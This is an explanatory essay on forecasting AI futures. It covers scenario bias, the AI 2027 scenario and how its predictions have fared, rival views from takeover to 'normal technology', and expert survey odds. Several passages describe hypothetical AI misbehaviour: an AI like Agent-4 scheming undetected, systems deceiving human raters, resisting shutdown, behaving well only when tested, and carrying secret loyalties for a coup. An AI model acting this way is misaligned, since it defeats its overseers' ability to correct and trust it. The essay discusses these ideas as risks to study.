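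That explanation doesn't work for the experiments in which people saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was a different man, the figure fell to 29%. So the error is more common when one detail seems to explain the other, which is also what makes a scenario good.

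People made the same mistake even when money was at stake. In another experiment, 125 students bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in 20 rolls of a die, with a $25 prize. About 65% chose a sequence that contained the whole of a shorter one on offer, so their choice could win only if the shorter one also won.

The wording of the question may matter. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. A forecaster can use the idea without settling the dispute. Asking "Out of 1,000 futures, how many include a suspension of relations, and how many of those also include an invasion of Poland?" makes the mistake hard to commit.

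### When the probabilities add up to 158%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades measuring the accuracy of political experts, tested scenario exercises by having experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to roughly 100%, as they should. Econlib (2006) reports that afterwards the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. They also raised their probabilities for things that then didn't happen.

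This probably happened because they stopped thinking of "Canada breaks up" as one vague possibility and started imagining particular versions of it. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta moves closer to the United States. Each version was vivid enough that they gave it a sizeable probability, and they found it hard to keep all the others in mind at the same time.

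In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, LeCompte adds that more detail made the inflation worse. Estimated probabilities rose more for scenarios in which things changed than for those in which they stayed the same. Specialists made larger errors than non-specialists. Foxes, Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas, made larger errors than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, although foxes are usually the better forecasters. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, while foxes moved towards the proportions the exercise had suggested. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that accuracy itself suffered.

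These results are awkward for anyone studying AI, because the people who would get the most out of a scenario workshop seem to be the ones it misleads most. For example, an invented reader who has just finished several vivid accounts of the future might give AI takeover 50%, eutopia 40%, a permanent autocracy 30%, and an ordinary future, in which AI is about as important as the internet, 38%. These add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 32%, 25%, 19% and 24%, which corrects the total but probably still leaves the ordinary future too low. She has read no gripping story about that future, and by Tetlock's results her reading has raised her estimates of the dramatic ones more.

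### The main criticisms

The model behind the dates in *AI 2027* was fragile. It relied on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, and its dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of that length takes as long as the last. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks and the doubling time is four months. At a steady rate, reaching tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes only 27 months, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite task length. The two curves are hard to distinguish at the start with only a few years of data. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, either. The authors also published a graph that showed the wrong curve, as they later acknowledged.

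In reply, they accepted that the approach had serious weaknesses, and by mid-2026 they had added two more approaches, one using AI companies' revenue and one using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer uplift because it has a clearer target, an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

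The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. But he also treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound for the current uplift, and starting from there would take 44 months. The new method is easier to understand, but its answer still depends a lot on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs to all three.

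Critics also complain that AI 2027 gives no probability for the story as a whole. It does give ranges for some parts. Its authors think, for instance, that the leap in capability during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. But many readers took the title as a prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years after the date in the story.

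The most likely year and the median can easily differ by three years. Suppose someone gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 18%, 2028 14%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 23%. The median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

The missing odds in AI 2027 matter more for the plot than for the dates. AI 2027 says in a footnote that its authors are not at all confident about the type of Pentagon contract in the story and chose one to make the story concrete. That detail is harmless, but both endings begin with somebody catching Agent-4 scheming, and AI 2027 calls it very plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would not be caught.

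*AI 2027* is also written as a story, with spies, a leaked memo and a committee deciding the fate of the world. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests reading it either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' millenarian outlook, and recommends both readings. The authors defend the concrete detail by arguing that an abstract version would have lost much of the project's value. That is a good reason to include details, but readers may still believe them too readily, just as a single clause about Poland swayed Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

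The two endings of AI 2027 help less than they might because they share everything up to October 2027, including very fast progress and a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Neither covers a future in which progress stalls or one in which alignment works the first time.

### How accurate it has been

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

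| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

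A pace below 100% means events took longer than in the story. Counting from publication in April 2025, the $500 billion valuation took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The length of coding tasks that AI could do grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' intended model, but at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that readers had seen.

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the measures. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. They graded their own predictions but, to their credit, led with the less flattering figure. Some of the qualitative predictions that came true were easy, and the authors admit that one passage was already true when they published it.

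It is unclear how much the story format contributed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people simply answered questions about the coming year. They were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 when it was actually 81%. They did worse than *AI 2027* on revenue, predicting only about half of what the AI companies earned.

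By mid-2026 the authors estimated that reality was running at about 70–90% of the story's pace. The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had not held up as well, because in it Beijing merges the country's AI research into a single effort, and the authors saw no sign of that. Their largest numerical error was on public concern with AI, which had not risen according to the survey they used.

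The authors use these grades to correct their forecasts. They calculate that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events move at 75% of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This is a sensible way to learn from a scenario as long as events follow roughly the same course, but a single speed can't account for events that go in another direction, as they did in China.

The good grades AI 2027 has received so far are weak evidence about whether the future will be utopian or dystopian. AI 2027 always presented its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extended existing trends. The question of whether people keep control of AI comes up in the later chapters, which nobody can grade yet. AI 2027 compares writing those chapters to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

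### A checklist for writing or reading one

1. Mark the branch points. These are the places where a different decision or discovery would change the ending. In *AI 2027* they include China's theft of Agent-2, the detection of Agent-4 and the committee's vote. The brand of a character's phone is decoration, and a cautious author keeps decoration to a minimum because it adds conviction without evidence.

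2. State the odds at each branch, given everything before it. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, and this is a simple way to do it. Suppose an AI like Agent-4 exists, and an author gives its developers a 40% chance of detecting the problem and a 60% chance of carrying on regardless if they do. If carrying on always means losing control, the published route to disaster has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. Now add the branch that the story leaves out. If the developers detect nothing (60%) and lose control in 70% of those cases, that is another 42%. The total is 66%, and most of it comes from a future that the story never describes. The numbers are invented, but an author who never writes any down can't notice such a gap.

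3. Make dated predictions, and decide in advance how to score them. Some should fall within a year or two, so that there is time to change course. The most useful ones would come out differently in a rival story. A prediction that AI companies' revenue will grow fits a eutopia and a takeover equally well.

4. Write a rival story with equal care. It needs its own causes, dates and characters, and it should disagree with the first about something fundamental, such as whether AI can speed up its own development very much. Ideally someone who believes the rival story writes it. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. With two or more stories in hand, the author should check that their probabilities, plus the probability of everything that nobody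 has written a story about, add up to 100%.

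## The arguments about which kind of future is more likely

Informed people hold roughly five positions on how advanced AI will turn out. Some expect it to go well by default. Some expect AI to seize control, and others expect people to lose power without any seizure. A fourth group thinks AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. A fifth expects humanity to survive and prosper but to miss most of what it could have had. This last position is mainly about how to judge a future rather than which events will happen, so someone can hold it and still make an optimistic forecast.

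### Good by default

Optimists point out that machines have destroyed jobs for more than two centuries, yet most people are far richer than their ancestors were. When a machine makes something cheaper, competition forces sellers to pass on much of the saving, and customers often buy more. If AI lets lawyers draft a contract in a fifth of the time, and clients want six times as many contracts at the new price, the lawyers have 20% more work than before.

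AI could also speed up science. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects it to produce as much as a century of progress in a few years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats this prediction as typical of AI executives. Hassabis's hopes for radical abundance rest on a similar idea. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that AI agents could bargain on people's behalf and settle conflicts that now cost too much to negotiate.

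None of these people thinks a good outcome is guaranteed. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that slowing AI down would likely be good if the world could do it elegantly. "By default" means only that science and trade push towards good outcomes and that society can handle the dangers without remaking itself first.

The argument from history is weakest where it assumes that people will always find other work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. Even if demand for contracts rises, lawyers gain nothing from it if AI does all their work.

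An optimist can reply that people don't need wages to be well off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and pays 60 of them to ordinary people for their work. If AI makes the economy ten times larger, and ordinary people receive only 10% of its income through shares, pensions and benefits, they get 100 units, two-thirds more than before. This works only if people whose work nobody needs can hold on to their 10%, and many pessimists deny that they could.

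### Catastrophe by default

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can inspect one to find out its goals. Training rewards behaviour, they say, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while a system is weak. They argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, and they conclude that a system much smarter than people would succeed at both.

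They use evolution as an illustration. Natural selection in effect trained humans to have children, and humans invented contraception once they were clever enough.

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* applies the same worry to the way companies train chatbots. People rate a system's answers, and the system learns to give answers that get high ratings. A weak system can usually do this most easily by doing what people asked, but a powerful enough system might get higher ratings by deceiving the raters. So the same method could work for years and then stop working as systems become more powerful.

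The AI Futures Project is less certain. One of the two endings of its scenario *AI 2027* leaves people in control, though the group found the other more plausible.

Each step is open to doubt. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. It might not, just as a country can grow rich and well armed without conquering its neighbours. Many AI systems with different goals might also hold each other in check.

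The shakiest step, though, is probably the one from "goals somewhat different from those intended" to "goals that leave no room for people". Today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and mostly do as they are told, which suggests that training conveys much of what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a misaligned system waiting for its chance would also behave well. They have a point, but it makes their position harder to test, because good behaviour is then very weak evidence either way. They would add that a company can fix a chatbot that fails, but nobody would get a second attempt once a system had taken over.

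### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that even if alignment works and every AI does what its owner wants, humanity could still end up powerless, without any malice or sudden leap in capability.

People control the institutions around them explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit control because institutions need them, which is easy to miss since nobody has ever lived without it. Even a dictator has to staff his secret police with people who could refuse an order or join a revolt. Culture has been under a similar constraint, since ways of life that stopped people from being productive tended to die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* especially praises the point that once human labour is obsolete, nothing keeps cultures within the range that keeps humans alive.

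People would give up this implicit control because each step benefits whoever takes it. A firm that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for a worker but not for an AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves fewer people to do the work and increases the need to switch to AI.

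Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, would not solve the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the government for their income just when it no longer needed their taxes. Citizens might also end up worse off than in relative disempowerment, where people at least stay comfortable. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, and they could struggle to afford necessities even while the economy looked rich.

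Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how this might begin inside a large firm. In their example, a new AI system in 2030 does a junior analyst's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. The firm stops hiring graduates, because that is easier than firing staff. It lays off its junior staff in the next downturn and its managers after further AI upgrades. Eventually only the top executives remain, and at a few firms the board replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and admit that regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow it.

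Drago and Laine compare the "intelligence curse" to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that taxes its people's work earns a return on schools and roads, but one funded by oil doesn't and may neglect them. The intelligence curse is the same incentive with AI in place of oil. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger, since an oil state still needs people to run things and will one day run out of oil.

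The evidence for a resource curse in oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a head each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per 1,000 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010.

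Drago and Laine also suggest that a government's budget can warn that the curse is taking hold, if it comes to resemble that of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which gets about a third from mining. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. But the two countries depend on resources for nearly the same share of revenue, and Norway is among the best places in the world to live. The source of the money matters less than who can hold the government to account when it starts to arrive, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

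Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the wealth when they see a threat to their rule. If they are right, AI police that could stop any uprising would remove rulers' reason to share it in a country like Oman. A democracy would be safer only as long as its rulers still had to leave office when they lost an election.

A small group could also take power quickly and deliberately. Forethought summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on three ways AI could make a coup easier. Builders could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution. They could give the systems secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. In each case the plotters would need far fewer human accomplices than a general planning a coup does today.

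Many critics find a coup more plausible than a gradual loss of power to AI. An owner can let AI run her company and still collect the profits, and if her AI advisers are honest, they will warn her when she is about to lose control. The people who own the AI therefore keep their power even if everyone else loses theirs. For this reason, one commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper calls concentration of power the more robust argument. The criticism seems right about humanity as a whole, but it offers little to people who own no shares. For most people, losing power to AI might not be very different from losing it to a few thousand owners.

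A different objection, from a reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, is that any AI that could automate the entire economy would already be dangerously capable, so people would lose control of it before they had time to worry about jobs. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that faster disasters could come first, but argues that gradual disempowerment would still threaten the worlds that avoided them. Kulveit and colleagues say there is no concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

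### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, arguing that both treat it as something like a separate species. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity, it will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change.

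Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, kept the old belts and shafts, and gained little. The gains came about 40 years later, once owners had rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. Models improve quickly, products follow, and some people adopt them early, but reorganising work takes decades.

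Narayanan restated the position in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". The most likely such discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He takes that possibility seriously but gives three main reasons why he doesn't think it would put everyone out of work.

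One is reliability. His team found that the accuracy of leading companies' models rose sharply over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then give it only those. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on every task, in which case it would complete a job made of five such tasks only 17% of the time.

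Another argument is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job still takes 70% as long as before, so engineers become about 1.4 times as productive. Even if coding and debugging took no time, they would be only 1.5 times as productive. Demand can easily grow enough to absorb that gain. Radiologists were famously predicted ten years ago to all but disappear within five years, but there are more of them now than there were then.

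The last reason is that some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new drug may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials no matter how clever its inventor is.

By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards removing such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, that starts its analysis from the bottlenecks and asks, for instance, how regulators could make drug testing faster. They still doubt that self-improvement is close. They had AI agents write research papers on open-ended problems in AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. STABL's aim is in some tension with the original argument, because if it clears the bottlenecks, AI will spread faster than that argument implies.

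The comparison with electricity is also open to objection, because AI may be able to do much of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Narayanan answers that AI improves mainly at what people can verify, and that judgment and creativity are hard to verify. In July he thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI has since settled major open problems in mathematics, which makes that claim look wrong, or at least too broad. He could fairly reply that these results fit his argument, since proofs are among the easiest things to verify.

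Others have abandoned the same position. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik writes that he used to take comfort in the idea that people would come up with ideas and AI would carry them out. He gave it up after his chatbot kept anticipating his ideas. When he asked it for a White House memo on a shortage of home carers, it added a political strategy that he hadn't requested. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect whether its claims are true.

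The view that AI will stay normal is strongest on things that need the consent of others, such as courts, regulators and patients in a drug trial. It is weaker on anything a company can do inside its own data centre. It is also partly a plan to keep AI normal, as well as a forecast. Narayanan calls a world in which AI owns companies and fires people dystopian whether or not the AI is aligned, and he wants policy to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition makes keeping AI normal very hard.

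### Survival, but far short of the best

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill, two philosophers at Forethought, imagine a world where everything above turns out well, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live happily and freely, on Earth or beyond it. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal suffers. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

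They measure the value of a future with gambles. The best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1, and extinction has a value of 0. If someone would prefer a coin toss between the two to a guarantee of common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5 to them. A future worth at least 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth at least 0.9 is a "eutopia", which is a much stricter use of that word than "very good by an attainable standard".

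Their first argument is that one mistake can ruin a future without anybody noticing. Past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims. Future societies will face harder choices. No way of treating digital minds, for example, is safe on every reasonable moral view. If societies treat them as property, they may wrong most of those alive. But if they give digital minds the vote, humans will soon be a small minority of voters, and whatever is valuable about human ways of living might disappear.

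They illustrate this with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single low factor makes the whole product low. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.1, the product is 0.1, even though the average is 0.82. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile.

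That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together because a wise society gets most things right, about 13% of futures would reach the halfway mark. If every factor were certain to score at least 0.8, nearly all futures would. The model shows only how a narrow target could arise.

Their second argument is about moral theories. On a "linear" view, twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone might prefer a view with an upper limit, on which one happy solar system already comes close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that it depends on what the limit covers:

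- If it covers the whole universe, humanity's share is probably so small that extra value is still roughly proportional to resources, and the view behaves like a linear one.
- If it covers only what humanity adds, and the view caps good and bad separately, then a spacefaring civilisation can't afford much suffering. One solar system's worth of misery, scattered over billions of galaxies, could cost it half the possible value.
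- If the view subtracts bad from good first and then applies the limit, the target is wide. But a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million of happiness, would then become a mostly great future with the addition of one pleasant solar system, which seems absurd.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy". Many readers will instead conclude that a theory is mistaken if it gives a world of a hundred billion happy people a value close to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and that it is hard to know how to act when unsure which theory is right. In one of their examples, someone splits their belief equally among three views. One gives common-sense utopia almost no value, and the other two give it 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, so this utopia barely counts as mostly great. They reject this way of averaging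 because it makes each theory's weight depend on how big the universe turns out to be, but they find that the plausible alternatives give conflicting answers.

The scoring can also mislead. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns of a "missing mood", because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren but might be wonderful for everybody in it.

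People may also be unable to do much about which future we get. According to a *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against the approach. People could still reach a narrow target if they aim for it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about doing the most good could trade with everyone else. For example, people who want comfortable lives near home might give up their claims to distant galaxies for little in return. The danger is extortion, since anyone who knows what the minority cares about can threaten to destroy it.

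### What would change people's minds

These disagreements come down to five questions, and evidence could bear on all of them, though not equally.

Yudkowsky and Soares care most about whether alignment keeps up with capability. Good behaviour alone does little to show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. A better test would be for one team to train a hidden goal into a model and a second team to try to find it without knowing what it is. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, that would support the optimists. A falling success rate would support the pessimists, as would finding that models behaved well only when they could tell they were being tested.

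A second question is whether people keep their bargaining power once nobody needs their work. The test is how a government behaves as it earns more and more of its revenue from AI companies. Drago and Laine's comparison to oil states looks too gloomy if that government still raises benefits when voters demand it and leaves office when it loses an election, but they were right if it lets its schools decay and postpones elections.

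To detect less visible losses of human control, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, suggests in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own because it falls if the AI gets better and also if people stop checking. An employer could tell these apart by planting a few obvious errors and counting how many the staff catch.

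The evidence about whether power will stay spread out is easier to interpret. It would be reassuring if several companies in several countries had models of similar quality, if armies bought AI from more than one supplier, and if outsiders could inspect the systems for secret loyalties. It would be alarming if one company or government kept a far better model to itself. But spreading power out mainly helps prevent coups. It could make gradual disempowerment worse, because fierce competition pushes firms and states to hand decisions to AI. Increasing or decreasing competition could therefore reduce one danger while making the other worse.

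Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with nearly everyone else about how fast change will come. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Evidence on this dispute will probably arrive sooner than on the others. In May 2026 Clark wrote that an unprecedented kind of technology could arrive within two years and bring bigger changes than anyone alive has experienced. He will look wrong if, by mid-2028, models are far more capable but most offices, hospitals and courts run much as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor will look wrong if AI agents start producing open-ended research that experts accept, and output per worker then jumps across the whole economy within a few years. Impressive benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict those too.

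Evidence can show whether people would aim at a demanding standard of "good", but not how demanding the standard ought to be. If people with more education, leisure and honest advice tended to agree more about values, a rich future society would be more likely to find the best futures and want them. If they disagreed more, most of the hope would rest on trade. The choice of standard can also change the odds more than any forecast of events. The invented Ana gave eutopia a 15% chance. If she adopted a linear view and counted only futures worth at least half of the best feasible one, her answer might fall below 1%, even though she would still expect the same things to happen.

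## Putting probabilities on good and bad outcomes

AI researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public have all estimated the odds of good and bad outcomes from AI. Most AI experts think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, but many of them also see a real chance of catastrophe. The estimates depend a great deal on who is asked and on the exact question.

### What AI researchers expect

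In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2,778 responses. The survey predates most of the AI progress that people now argue about. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

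For the main question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, fast-rising human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

About 68% of respondents gave good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

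The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The mean is higher because one researcher in ten gave at least 25%. A 5% median means that the researcher in the middle of the range thinks disaster has a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against reading it as "5% of researchers expect disaster".

The same article gives the average answer for all five outcomes in the 2022 round: 24% extremely good, 26% on balance good, 18% neutral, 17% on balance bad and 14% extremely bad. In 2023 the average for the extremely bad outcome fell to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

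### What a panel expected in 2026

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked participants about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect.

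These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every expert thought a positive effect had a 60% chance, all of them might answer "positive", and the figure would be 100%.

People can expect AI to have a positive effect and still expect the world to get worse. In an Atlantic Council survey of strategists and foresight specialists, described in IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect over ten years, but 63% expected the world to be worse off at the end of that period.

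LEAP's next round, in May and June 2026, covered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

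The experts' median probability was 62% for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this 70%, and the public 35%. Someone can expect such an event and still expect AI, like cars or electricity, to do far more good than harm.

### Why two groups of forecasters did not converge

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

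They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, there were fewer than a million people or the world economy produced under $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This slight convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

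Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

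An example from the study helps explain why even a good crux does so little. A concerned person who starts at 25% gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of the two must equal the original 25%, because anyone who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. Even after the reassuring event, this person's estimate would be about 50 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

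The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term: when AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

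The groups came much closer on a broader question, which covered extinction, a halving of the population, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The size of their disagreement therefore depended on the period and the outcomes covered. Several sceptics also considered a 1% risk of catastrophe in the shorter term unacceptably high.

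### What distorts the numbers

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, almost the same share as in LEAP. Only 17% of the public did, compared with 42% in LEAP. The public hasn't cheered up since Pew asked in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in June 2026, compared with 11% in August 2024.

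A more likely explanation is that LEAP's public group is mostly made up of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. Weighting can make such a group match the population on traits like age, but probably not on interest in the subject. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected a positive effect, so an expert panel's results also depend on its balance of men and women.

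Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took its survey, and those frightened of AI may have been more likely to respond. This probably doesn't explain the 5% median, because the invitation didn't mention risk, and researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%.

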